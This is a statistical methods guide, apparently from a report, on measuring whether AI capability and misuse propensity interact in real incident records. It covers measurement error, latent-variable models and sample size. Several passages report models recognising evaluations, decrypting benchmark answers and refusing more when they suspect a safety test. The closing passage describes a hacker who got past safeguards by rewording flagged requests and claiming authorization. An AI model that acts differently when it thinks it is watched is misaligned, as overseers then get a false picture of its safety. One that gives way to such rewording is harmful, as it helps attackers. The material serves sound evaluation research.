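Some errors depend on the traits themselves. Suppose the measured propensity score S contains k times capability:

S = P + kC

A benchmark that awards more points for more useful harmful answers would make k positive. Capable models that hide their willingness during tests would make it negative. Substituting P = S − kC into the log-rate model gives:

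log(rate) = b₀ + (b₁ − kb₂)C + b₂S + b₃CS − kb₃C²

Part of the interaction has moved into a C² term. If the analyst leaves out C² and the true traits are uncorrelated, the estimated product coefficient is roughly b₃ ÷ (1 + 2k²), or two thirds of b₃ when k is ±0.5. Including C² recovers b₃.

But the additive contrast can still be badly wrong, because a capable and a weak system with the same score S differ in propensity P. The four corners therefore don't compare systems at the same two levels of propensity, although the analyst thinks they do. The table gives incidents per 10 million sessions, using the earlier invented coefficients with C and S one unit above or below average.

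| k | Both scores low | Only capability high | Only propensity score high | Both scores high | Additive contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.13 | 2.67 | 2 | 13.5 | 8.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.78 | 4 | 9 | 3.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 8 | 6 | −2.69 |

The true relationship is the same in every row. With a k of −0.5, the analyst would report more than twice the real synergy, because the capable models have a higher propensity than their scores indicate. The estimated synergy has the wrong sign when k is 0.5.

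Capability scores can contain this kind of error too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Counting those answers as correct would overstate the model's search ability.

### Models that suspect a test

A negative k is a reasonable worry. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment results. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

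Anthropic's internal readings are consistent with this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings connected a model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

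The trend isn't uniform. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The drop doesn't prove that awareness fell, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in its output.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on misuse propensity. The researchers gave four open-weight models the same harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, with and without a note saying the conversation was a scored safety test. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points, but refusals of harmless requests by only 3.9. Even a note saying a safety team would review the logs raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than a note about ordinary logging.

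Telling a model about a test may affect it differently from letting it guess. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models that recognized a test refused more. What the model thinks the test is for also seems to matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes suspicion of a capability test, which is associated with compliance, from suspicion of a safety test.

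The evidence that newer models react more strongly is much weaker. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, tested cheating in one environment, not compliance with harmful requests.

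By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Only telling the agents about the evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed their success rates substantially. The study measured decisions by agents facing warnings or restrictions, so it is weak evidence about compliance with harmful requests. It is still a reason not to assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is in real use.

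If suspicion does lower measured propensity most in capable models, it may do so by a proportion instead of a fixed amount, since a model that already refuses nearly every request can't comply much less. A proportional drop can make additive effects look synergistic. Suppose unwilling models comply with 10% of harmful requests and willing ones with 30%, and that willingness truly adds 4 incidents at either capability level, raising the rate from 2 to 6 in weak models and from 4 to 8 in capable ones. If testing halves compliance in capable models only, they will score 5% and 15%. Ten points of measured compliance will then go with 2 extra incidents in weak models and 4 in capable ones.

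### Errors in the incident records

*Regression and Causality* (2020) notes that an analyst can ignore random error in the outcome of a linear model if it only adds noise. Incident records have a different problem, because an investigator may name the wrong model or a coder may put the incident in the wrong category.

The next table shows the additive contrast after four such errors, for four invented systems with equal use. In one case the true rates are 2, 4, 6 and 12, with a contrast of 4. In the other they are 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a contrast of 0.

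| Error | Recorded contrast if the true one is 4 | Recorded contrast if the true one is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators assign 20% of incidents to one of the four systems at random | 3.2 | 0 |
| Investigators blame the capable, willing system for 20% of the others' incidents | 8 | 4 |
| Coders count accidents as misuse: 1 for each weak system, 3 for each capable one | 4 | 0 |
| Coders make that mistake only for willing systems | 6 | 2 |

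Attributing incidents to models at random weakens the estimated synergy between capability and misuse propensity, while attributing them to the model coders already suspect makes synergy appear where there is none. Accidents miscounted as misuse leave the additive interaction contrast unchanged if they rise with capability alone. But coders inflate the contrast if they more readily label an accident as misuse when the model has a reputation for complying with harmful requests.

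The product coefficient is less robust here. When the true contrast is 4, the multiplicative ratio should be 1, but random blame raises it to 1.15 and counting accidents for every system lowers it to 0.92. Detection that varies with capability distorts the additive contrast but not the ratio.

Coders should classify incidents without seeing the model's name. If two people classify a sample of records this way and settle their disagreements, the analyst can estimate how often accidents are misclassified as misuse and subtract the expected number of these errors from each misuse count.

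### Estimate the error, then correct for it

Repeated measures come first because the other corrections need an estimate of reliability. The analyst tests every version on two comparable sets of requests, and the correlation between the two scores estimates the reliability of a score from one set. Averaging the scores also reduces the error. If the score from one set has a reliability of 0.7, the average of two has 0.82 and the average of four has 0.90. But with 40 versions, a reliability estimate of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.83.

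Repeating a test won't reveal errors caused by the model recognizing it, because a model that recognizes one set of test requests will probably recognize another, and the shared error will look like part of the trait. The second measure therefore has to be of a different kind. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. Suspicion of being tested was about as common as in real use, and much rarer than in traditional evaluations. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, although one prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Public chats gave weaker but still informative predictions, so outsiders could use the method too.

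Plotting the gap between each model's test score and its replay score against capability would give an estimate of k. Subtracting kC from each test score then removes the contamination.

*Regression calibration* deals with random error by replacing each score with the best estimate of the true trait given both scores, and then fitting the model as usual. It needs the two reliabilities and the correlation between the scores. Suppose the analyst fits the additive model to standardised scores with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a correlation of 0.3, and gets:

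incidents per 10 million sessions = 5 + 2.18C + 2.75P + 0.66CP

For normally distributed scores, the best estimates of the traits are:

capability = 0.890 × capability score + 0.033 × propensity score

propensity = 0.099 × capability score + 0.670 × propensity score

The first weight is (r₁ − ρ²) ÷ (1 − ρ²) and the second is ρ(1 − r₁) ÷ (1 − ρ²). Swapping r₁ for r₂ gives the weights for propensity. The true coefficients a₁ and a₂ must therefore satisfy:

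2.18 = 0.890a₁ + 0.099a₂

2.75 = 0.033a₁ + 0.670a₂

The solution gives effects of about 2 for capability and about 4 for propensity. Measurement error had slightly inflated the effect of capability and reduced the effect of propensity by almost a third. Dividing the product term's coefficient by the product's reliability of 0.66 gives 1, so the additive contrast across the four corners rises from 2.64 to 4.

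The correction adds no information. If the product coefficient had a standard error of 0.40, its interval would run from −0.12 to 1.44 before the correction and from −0.19 to 2.19 after it, and both intervals include zero.

In a log-rate model, this arithmetic is only approximate. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) divides a log-odds coefficient by the reliability of noisy usage data, but warns that this may over-correct when the outcome is highly nonlinear. The error model also has to match the main model. *Exposure measurement error correction in longitudinal studies with discrete outcomes* (2025) found substantial bias when the error model left out an interaction that belonged in it. If suspicion reduces measured willingness by a larger share in capable models, the error depends on propensity times capability. *Measurement error models with interactions* (Midthune,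 Carroll and colleagues, 2016) extends regression calibration to errors of that form.

*Simulation-extrapolation* (SIMEX) makes the error worse in order to learn what removing it would do. It needs the error variance, and *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) sets out the steps:

1. Add extra random error to the noisy score and refit the model.
2. Repeat this many times at several amounts of added error, and average the coefficient at each.
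3. Fit a curve to those averages.
4. Extend the curve back to the point where there would be no error.

Suppose the true product coefficient is 1, capability is measured without error and propensity has a reliability of 0.7. The estimated coefficient is 0.70 with the existing error, 0.54 with twice the error variance and 0.44 with three times. Extending a quadratic curve through those points to zero error gives 0.92, while a straight line through the first two gives 0.86. The corrected estimate therefore depends on the choice of curve, and with two noisy scores there is less guidance on choosing one. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) reports very limited work on using SIMEX for errors in several variables, though *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation* (2018) describes a version for analysts who know how the errors vary together.

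A *Bayesian error model* jointly estimates how the true traits produce the scores and how they produce incidents, using plausible ranges that the analyst supplies for the reliabilities and k. The resulting interval for the additive contrast includes the measurement uncertainty, which makes the method suitable for a dataset of a few dozen versions. The incident data alone will provide little information about k, since a C² term could come from contamination or from a real curve. With several indicators of each trait, the analyst can extend this to a latent-variable model.

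When the reliabilities are unknown, the analyst should repeat the correction over a plausible range of values. In the worked example, reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 give a corrected product coefficient of 0.80, and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1.47. The estimated synergy changes in size but stays positive.

The sign is much more sensitive to k. If an analyst took the earlier log-rate example at face value and reported a contrast of 3.47, the true contrast would be zero if k were −0.3, meaning that tests understate propensity by 0.3 points on the standardised scale for each standard deviation of capability.

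## Model the traits as latent variables

To correct for random error, the analyst has so far had to estimate the scores' reliability separately or assume it. If each model version has several scores for each trait, a single statistical model can estimate the reliabilities and the synergy together. *Structural equation modelling* (SEM) does this by treating capability and misuse propensity as *latent traits*, which are not observed directly, and the test scores as *indicators*, or imperfect measures, of those traits.

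### The two parts of the model

The measurement part describes how the traits produce the scores:

capability test score = ν + λC + ε

propensity test score = ν + λP + ε

Each test has its own average ν, error ε and *loading* λ, which is how steeply the score rises with the trait. C and P now stand for the true traits, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they may be correlated.

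The structural part is the earlier log-rate model, with the true traits in place of the scores:

log(expected incidents) = log(sessions) + b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃CP

For cybercrime incidents, an analyst might use these seven indicators. The loadings are invented and apply to standardised scores.

| Trait | Indicator | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.9 |
| Capability | Success on harmless hacking challenges, leaving out refused runs | 0.8 |
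| Capability | LMArena rating | 0.7 |
| Propensity | Compliance with HarmBench's openly harmful requests | 0.6 |
| Propensity | Compliance with harmful requests in neutral wording | 0.7 |
| Propensity | Compliance by the fifth round with a persistent attacker | 0.8 |
| Propensity | Compliance in replayed real conversations | 0.8 |

A loading of 0.9 means the trait accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the score. The analyst can calculate this share from the correlations between tests. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two capability scores is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations here are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the two that involve the Epoch index and dividing by the third gives the index's reliability, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81.

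The calculation goes wrong if two tests share something besides the trait. If the hacking challenges were also part of the Epoch index, a lucky result on them would raise both scores. The model would count that shared luck as capability and overestimate both loadings. The analyst should either drop one of the two tests or let their errors correlate.

### Why the product is hard to estimate

Neither C nor P is in the dataset, so the analyst can't multiply them to create a CP column. The product also isn't normally distributed, even when both traits are. If the traits are uncorrelated, most versions have a product near zero and a few have a very large one. The product's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is then 9, compared with 3 for a normal variable. If the traits are correlated, the product is also skewed.

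Klein and Moosbrugger (2000), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Latent Interaction Effects with the LMS Method*, point out that an outcome that depends on such a product can't be normally distributed either. Many standard SEM methods assume a normal distribution, so they can give misleading standard errors.

### Multiply the indicators

Kenny and Judd (1984), in *Estimating the Nonlinear and Interactive Effects of Latent Variables*, used products of test scores as indicators of the latent product. Suppose a centred capability score equals gC + u and a centred propensity score equals hP + w, where u and w are errors. Then:

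capability score × propensity score = ghCP + gCw + hPu + uw

The loading on CP is the product of the two original loadings, so the model has no new loadings to estimate. If g is 0.6 and h is 0.7, the loading on CP is 0.42. If the traits and errors are normal, the variances of all four terms follow from quantities already in the model. For example, the variance of CP is the variance of C times the variance of P, plus the square of the covariance between C and P. In a simulated sample of 500 cases, Kenny and Judd recovered a true interaction of 0.70 as 0.71.

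But the software has to enforce all these relationships as constraints while fitting the model, and the constraints on the variances are wrong if the traits aren't normally distributed. Marsh, Wen and Hau dropped the constraints in *Structural Equation Models of Latent Interactions* (2004) and let the software estimate the products' loadings and variances freely. In their four simulation studies, the constrained method did worse than the unconstrained method and two other new methods. The unconstrained method was the easiest to apply.

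The analyst still has to choose which scores to multiply. Three capability tests and four propensity tests give 12 possible products, or three if each test is used at most once. Irmer, Klein and Schermelleh-Engel note in *Estimating power in complex nonlinear structural equation modeling including moderation effects* (2024) that the choice of pairs may affect the estimates arbitrarily.

A bigger problem is that the standard forms of these methods need a continuous outcome. An analyst could use the logarithm of each version's observed incident rate, but that logarithm is undefined for versions with no incidents.

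### Integrate over the traits

Klein and Moosbrugger's *latent moderated structural equations* (LMS) avoid product indicators. If capability is held at one value, a continuous outcome depends on propensity in a straight line:

outcome = (b₀ + b₁C) + (b₂ + b₃C)P + error

When C is fixed at a single value, the other variables are normally distributed. The overall distribution is therefore a mixture of normal distributions, one for each possible value of C, and the software can approximate it well using 16 values of C.

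In 500 simulated samples of 400 cases each, with a true interaction of 0.70, the LMS estimates had a standard deviation of 0.094. A constrained product-indicator method had a standard deviation of 0.161, but its average reported standard error was 0.112, so its results looked more certain than they were.

LMS is more vulnerable if the traits aren't normally distributed. Klein and Moosbrugger simulated two strongly skewed traits with no interaction, and the interaction test was significant in 10.4% of samples instead of the intended 5%. Irmer and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of about 6.5% for the unconstrained method with non-normal predictors, though from a different simulation. This matters here because misuse propensity may well be skewed. *Testing the normality assumption in latent interaction models* offers a test for non-normality.

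Kiefer and colleagues extended the approach to counts by integrating over both traits. For each version, the model calculates:

likelihood = ∫∫ f(incidents | C, P) × f(test scores | C, P) × f(C, P) dC dP

The software replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a grid of possible trait values. At each grid point, it calculates how probable the version's incident count and test scores would be if those values were its true traits. C and P are ordinary numbers there, so their product is too.

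The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With fifteen values per dimension, the two traits make 225 combinations, and adding random effects for developers and model families raises the total to 50,625.

Kiefer and colleagues compared this model with ordinary Poisson regression on samples of 100 to 1,000 cases, with three indicators per trait and reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. The ordinary regression understated real interactions by 5.6% to 33.2%. The latent model's average error ranged from −4.9% to 8.2% and was always below 5% in samples of at least 200.

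A further simulation with overdispersed counts showed a larger difference in the confidence intervals. The ordinary regression's 95% intervals contained the true value only 19.9% of the time in the worst case, while the latent model's contained it at least 90.4% of the time. The latent model made the estimate of the interaction more accurate but barely improved the chance of detecting one, which rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

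### Estimate the traits by Bayesian sampling

Bayesian estimation replaces the grid with posterior draws. Each draw contains plausible values for every version's C and P as well as for the coefficients, so the software can multiply C by P. This makes it practical to include random effects for developers.

The analyst also has to specify *priors*, which are assumptions about how plausible different values are before seeing the data. With little data, the results depend heavily on them. *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads* (2025), which compares methods for data on pairs of people, found that Bayesian estimation did not automatically improve precision in small samples. Without correct informative priors, the main advantage of Bayesian estimation was that it represented uncertainty more realistically.

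Cox and Kelcey (2025), in *Comparing Bayesian estimation and structural-after-measurement approaches for structural equation models*, ran the comparison most relevant to AI data. They simulated datasets with a true interaction of 0.2 and 30, 60 or 90 clusters, such as therapists with several patients each. They tried Bayesian estimation with vague priors and with informative priors centred on the true values, which a real analyst wouldn't know. They also tried estimating each trait before the interaction, with and without a correction for error.

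In one set of simulations, both traits were properties of the cluster, much as capability and propensity are properties of a model version with several quarters of records. With 30 clusters of 50 observations each, all the methods had modest average bias, but the estimates from both Bayesian methods and the corrected method had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.23, so a typical sample could easily yield an estimate near zero or twice the true interaction. With 90 clusters, the standard deviations were still 0.09 to 0.11.

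Another set of simulations combined a trait that varied within clusters with one that varied only between them. AI data would look like this if capability varied between versions but propensity varied only between developers. Bayesian estimation with vague priors failed to converge in 44% to 74% of these runs, and at worst its estimates averaged 0.26 too low, enough to reverse the sign. The corrected method failed in at most 2% of runs, with an average bias of no more than 0.02.

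Cox and Kelcey's first Bayesian results were also badly wrong because of a bug in version 8.11 of Mplus, a popular SEM program. An analyst should therefore test the software on simulated data with known answers before trusting its results on real incidents.

### Why factor scores do not remove the error

A version's test scores give only estimates of its traits, called *factor scores*. Putting these into an ordinary regression is a shortcut that treats them as the traits themselves.

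Suppose factor scores estimate two uncorrelated traits, each with a reliability of 0.8. If each score equals the true trait plus error, the product of the two scores has a reliability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so its coefficient in a linear model is 36% too small. Another kind of factor score pulls each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. This corrects the coefficient in this simple case, but the scores vary less than the traits do. If the analyst standardises them, as is common, the coefficient is 20% too small.

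In a log-rate model, uncertainty about a trait also raises the expected incident rate above the rate at the best guess, because exponentials curve upwards. In the earlier example, where b₂ is ln 3 and b₃ is ln 0.75, suppose capability is known exactly and propensity has a remaining variance of 0.2. The expected rate is then about 21% above the rate at the best guess for versions one standard deviation below average in capability, but only about 7% above it for versions one standard deviation above average. This difference distorts the estimated interaction even if every guess is as good as possible.

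The regression also treats the factor scores as exact, so its standard errors omit the uncertainty in them. In Cox and Kelcey's simulations, uncorrected factor scores understated the interaction by 0.03 to 0.06, or 15% to 30%. The corrected method, Croon's correction, calculates the covariances between the factor scores, adjusts them for the unreliability estimated in the measurement part, and fits the structural part to the adjusted covariances.

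Lai and Hsiao (2021) take a similar approach in their two-stage path analysis, which accounts for the unreliability of each factor score in the second stage. In small samples, the method converged more often and controlled false positives better than ordinary SEM. However, their simulations covered simpler models without latent interactions.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | Suits incident counts? | Software |
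|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained product indicators | Normal traits and errors | No | LISREL |
| Unconstrained product indicators | Sensible choice of products | No | lavaan and semTools in R |
| LMS | Normal traits and errors | Not in its original form | Mplus; nlsem and modsem in R |
| Kiefer and colleagues' count model | Normal traits and errors | Yes | Mplus, Stata, Stan, R |
| Bayesian estimation | The chosen distributions and priors | Yes | Stan, Mplus |
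| Croon's correction | Normal traits | Not yet | R and Mplus |

For incident data, the choice is between the count model and its Bayesian version. The Bayesian version is probably better when the data include several developers with related AI model versions, as long as the analyst can defend the priors.

No method makes up for a small dataset. Irmer and colleagues calculated how many cases each of four methods needs for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that explains 1.25% of the variance in a continuous outcome. LMS needed 518, factor scores 547, unconstrained product indicators 564 and plain averages of the test scores 602. LMS needs 84 fewer cases than plain averages, but an analyst with 40 versions would still be nearly 480 short. With 40 versions, the interaction would have to explain roughly 16% of the variance for the analyst to have the same 80% chance of detecting it.

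### How well AI data fit

The model with seven indicators has 27 parameters: an average, a loading and an error variance for each indicator, the correlation between the traits, four regression coefficients and the overdispersion. The default minimum sample size in Irmer and colleagues' software is five cases per parameter, which would mean 135 versions here. Squared terms and random effects add parameters and so raise this minimum.

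Adding every available benchmark would make this worse. *Covariance-Based Structural Equation Modeling in Small-Sample Settings with p > n* (2026) notes that many settings described as "small-sample" still have fewer variables than cases. An analyst with 60 benchmarks and 40 versions would have more variables than cases, and standard SEM can't fit the resulting covariance matrix without special methods.

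The measurement part doesn't need incident records, so an analyst could estimate the loadings from a few hundred models with published test scores, then hold them fixed while fitting the structural part to the 40 versions with usable incident data. This assumes that the tests relate to the traits in the same way in both groups. If many of the models are closely related, the estimates will look more precise than they are, because a quirk shared by one family counts as many separate observations.

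**Missing scores.** If a version has no LMArena rating, the count model can leave that test out of its likelihood and estimate the version's capability from the other tests, with more uncertainty. Product indicators lose more data because each product needs both scores. If 30% of the scores on each of two tests are missing independently, 51% of the products are missing. Both methods may give biased estimates if developers withhold bad safety results, since the missing propensity scores would then tend to be high.

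**Tests that measure both traits.** A propensity test may also depend on capability, for example because capable models recognize it as a test. The measurement part can allow for this with a second loading, κ:

propensity test score = ν + λP + κC + ε

But the model can't estimate κ for every test at once. Suppose capability contaminates all four propensity tests in the same proportion, so that each score equals λ(P + kC) plus error. A model that treats P + kC as the trait will fit the scores perfectly, so fit statistics can't be used to detect the mistake. As the earlier example showed, even a modest k can account for all the apparent synergy.

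The analyst therefore needs at least one test that capability doesn't contaminate. Replayed conversations are the best candidate in the list, because AI models less often suspect that they're being tested there. The analyst can set κ to zero for the replays and then estimate it for the other tests. If capability contaminates the replays too, all the estimates will be biased.

Easy tasks also help separate propensity from capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote low-difficulty questions for their propensity tests so that a lack of ability wouldn't determine the answers. Scores that combine compliance and answer usefulness are poor indicators, because a linear loading can't represent a product of the two traits.

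Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used instructions to push models towards or away from a tendency. For most combinations of model and tendency, the strength of the instruction correlated with the measured tendency at 0.9 or higher. Misuse propensity may also depend on the instructions a company gives its model, so the tests should use the same instructions as the deployed product.

A curved effect can look like an interaction even after measurement error is removed, so the structural part of the model should include C² and P². With these terms, a correct latent model can fully separate the curve from the interaction, unlike a regression on noisy scores.

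Each loading also represents a linear relationship between a trait and a score. If a benchmark compresses differences near 100%, the estimated effect of capability may curve as a result. Converting percentages to log-odds reduces this problem by spreading out the top of the scale, so scores of 50%, 90% and 99% become 0, 2.2 and 4.6.

### When to fix the reliabilities instead

With fewer than about 100 versions, a simpler model is usually the better choice. The analyst averages the tests for each trait into one score and treats that score as the trait's only indicator. Its error variance comes from a reliability that the analyst has estimated elsewhere:

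error variance = λ² × (1 ÷ reliability − 1)

For a reliability of 0.7, the error variance is 0.43λ². The model has 10 parameters instead of 27, and the software still handles the product properly because it integrates over both traits. The analyst can refit the model with several plausible reliabilities to see whether the additive contrast changes much.

Kiefer and colleagues used this approach for one of two traits in a study of 227 Ugandan war survivors. They tested whether the number of trauma types people had experienced interacted with "mental defeat", a loss of mental resistance during trauma, in predicting dissociative symptoms. They fixed the reliability of the trauma score at 0.82, based on repeated answers to that questionnaire. The product coefficient was −0.25 in an ordinary regression (p = 0.073) and −0.48 in the latent model (p = 0.016). Its standard error also rose, from 0.14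 to 0.20.

They had another reason for using a single score. Surviving a natural disaster and being in an accident both add to a person's trauma, but one needn't make the other more likely, so the items don't reflect a common cause. Misuse propensity might be similar. A developer could train a model to refuse malware requests but not fraud requests, and the two compliance rates would then be only weakly related. If the propensity tests barely correlate, the analyst should use the score for the relevant harm domain and not assume a general willingness to help with harm.

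### What to check and report

The analyst should first fit the measurement part alone. The usual fit statistics are available at this stage, such as the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with one in which the tests are unrelated. Large leftover correlations between tests can reveal shared errors or a test that measures both traits.

LMS software generally doesn't give these statistics once the model includes a latent product. The usual workaround is to fit the model without the interaction, then add it and use a likelihood-ratio test to see whether the fit improves, as *Secularity, abortion, assisted dying and the future of conscientious objection*, a study of attitudes, does. For incident data, both models should include the squared terms, because otherwise the improvement might only reflect a curved effect of one trait. Klein and Moosbrugger found that the test worked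 well with 400 cases and normal traits, but this is little evidence of how it performs with 40 cases.

The analyst can check how well the test performs at that size by simulating a few hundred datasets with the same number of versions, the same developers and the same missing scores. Half should contain synergy of the size the analyst hopes to detect, and the rest none. If the test detects synergy nearly as often in both halves, its result on the real data is weak evidence for or against synergy.

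Convergence is a necessary but weak check on a Bayesian model. In *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads*, the standard convergence statistic was perfect with only five pairs of people, although the estimates were extremely uncertain. The analyst should also refit the model with wider and narrower priors, especially for b₃ and any loadings on the second trait. If the additive contrast is clearly positive only with narrow priors, much of the evidence comes from the priors.

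The report should give every loading with its interval, the correlation between the traits, the share of missing scores for each test, and any loadings or reliabilities the analyst fixed. The main result is still the additive contrast, now between versions one standard deviation above and below average on the true traits. It should appear next to the contrast from the ordinary regression on the same versions, so readers can see how much of the estimated synergy comes from correcting for measurement error.

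## Judge whether the data can answer, and what experiments add

A few dozen model versions may be too few to detect synergy, even if the analyst measures both traits perfectly and fits the right equation. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show that the traits caused the pattern, because people who misuse AI also choose which models to use.

### Why interactions need more data

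In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) compares an interaction with a *main effect*, the average effect of one variable across all levels of the other. Suppose an experiment has two equal groups, and half of each group gets a treatment. The treatment's main effect is the difference between two averages, each from half the data. The interaction is the difference between the treatment's effects in the two groups. Estimating it requires four averages, each from a quarter of the data, so its standard error is twice that of the main effect.

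Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, if a treatment adds 15 points in one group and 25 in the other, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. Relative to its standard error, the interaction is then a quarter as large as the main effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the study needs 16 (4²) times as many cases to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

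The half-size assumption is a judgement about typical research, and Gelman's 2023 explanation shows how much the data requirement depends on it. If the effects in the two groups are 10 and 30, estimating the interaction takes 4 times as much data as estimating the main effect. If they are 0 and 40, it takes no more data. With the earlier invented rates of 2, 4, 6 and 12, more propensity adds 4 incidents to the weak system and 8 to the capable one. The main effect is then 6 and the interaction is 4, so the interaction takes 9 times as much data.

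Gelman calculated that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times too large. A large estimated synergy in a small dataset is therefore likely to be exaggerated, even if some synergy exists.

Testing each group separately doesn't avoid the problem. Data Colada notes that researchers often report an interaction because an effect is significant in one group but not in the other. Suppose propensity adds 4 incidents among capable models (p = 0.03) and 3 among weak ones (p = 0.10), each with a standard error of 1.8. The difference between the two effects is 1, with a standard error of 2.5, which is no evidence of synergy.

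Real-world data also contain few cases where both variables are extreme, which are the most useful for detecting an interaction. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, simulated experiments and field studies with the same true interaction, the same amount of noise and 100 cases each. In the experiments, both variables were always at an extreme, −1 or +1, with a quarter of the cases in each combination. In the field studies, they followed bell curves over the same range. The experiments detected the interaction 74% of the time and the field studies 9%. A field study would have needed 1,923 cases to match an experiment with 100.

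The reason is that a system with average propensity has a product term of zero however capable it is, so it says almost nothing about the interaction. If the two scores are independent, the variation available for estimating the product coefficient is:

unique variance of the product = variance of capability × variance of propensity

Halving the standard deviation of both scores cuts this to a sixteenth. An analyst who studied only leading models from careful developers could easily lose that much.

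McClelland and Judd found the same problem in a survey of 1,646 adolescents. Protective factors weakened the link between risk factors and problem behaviour about as much as theory allowed, but the interaction explained only 1% of the remaining variation. So few adolescents scored at the extremes of both measures that the survey was as informative as an experiment with 65 people.

An analyst of AI incidents should look hard for model versions at the extremes, such as weak models that refuse nearly everything, rather than add more from the middle of the range.

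### Simulate the study before running it

MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes the basic method for estimating power, the chance of detecting a real effect: generate random data many times, fit the model to each dataset and count the significant results. Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, points out that an interaction requires four assumed effect sizes where a simple regression requires one. For incident data, the analyst needs to choose:

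1. The number of model versions, and how they divide into families and developers.
2. The sessions for each version, the baseline incident rate and the overdispersion.
3. The correlation between capability and propensity, and whether either is skewed.
4. The reliability of each score.
5. The true interaction, stated as incident rates at the four corners.

The program draws true traits for each version, calculates the expected incidents, draws random counts and adds error to the scores. It then fits the planned model, including its squared terms, and calculates an interval for the additive contrast. If the analyst has already scored the real versions, the simulation should use those scores, because they show how rare the extremes are.

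The analyst should run this simulation at least 1,000 times with the smallest synergy that would change a decision, and as many times with effects that only add up. The share of intervals entirely above zero is the power in the first set and the false positive rate in the second. The false positive rate matters a lot because the form of a log-rate model tends to produce synergy on the additive scale.

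This rough calculation of what to expect uses the invented coefficients from earlier, which imply a contrast of 3.47 extra incidents per 10 million sessions. It assumes that the traits are uncorrelated and perfectly measured, that the versions are unrelated, and that the overdispersion α is 0.5.

| Versions | Expected incidents per version | Total incidents | Standard error of the contrast | Chance of detecting synergy |
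|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.65 | 26% |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.28 | 33% |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.84 | 99% |

Ten times as many incidents from the same 40 versions barely help, while the same 2,000 incidents spread over 400 versions almost settle the matter. More incidents give a better estimate of each version's own rate, but they can't reveal whether an unusually high rate comes from the version's traits or from something else about it. The noise in a version's log rate has a variance of about:

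α + 1 ÷ expected incidents

The second part shrinks toward zero as incidents accumulate, but α stays at 0.5. Detecting this synergy with 80% probability would require about 180 versions with 5 incidents each, or about 130 with unlimited incidents. Noisy scores or related versions would raise both numbers.

### Offenders choose their models

If capable, compliant models have the highest incident rates, the reason may be that they make attacks more likely to succeed or that attackers prefer to use them. Reports from 2026 suggest that attackers do choose between models, though not by any single criterion.

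*How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026), a study by the security company ReliaQuest that covers dark-web forums, reports that criminals want a model that complies and stays on task, but also weigh reliability and cost. Forkast describes an attacker who tested Claude Code, Qwen and GLM before settling on DeepSeek, because safety controls on other models blocked the work. But Lawfare describes a hacker who used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, even though some alternatives had weaker safeguards. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests, stressed that he had authorization, and carried on.

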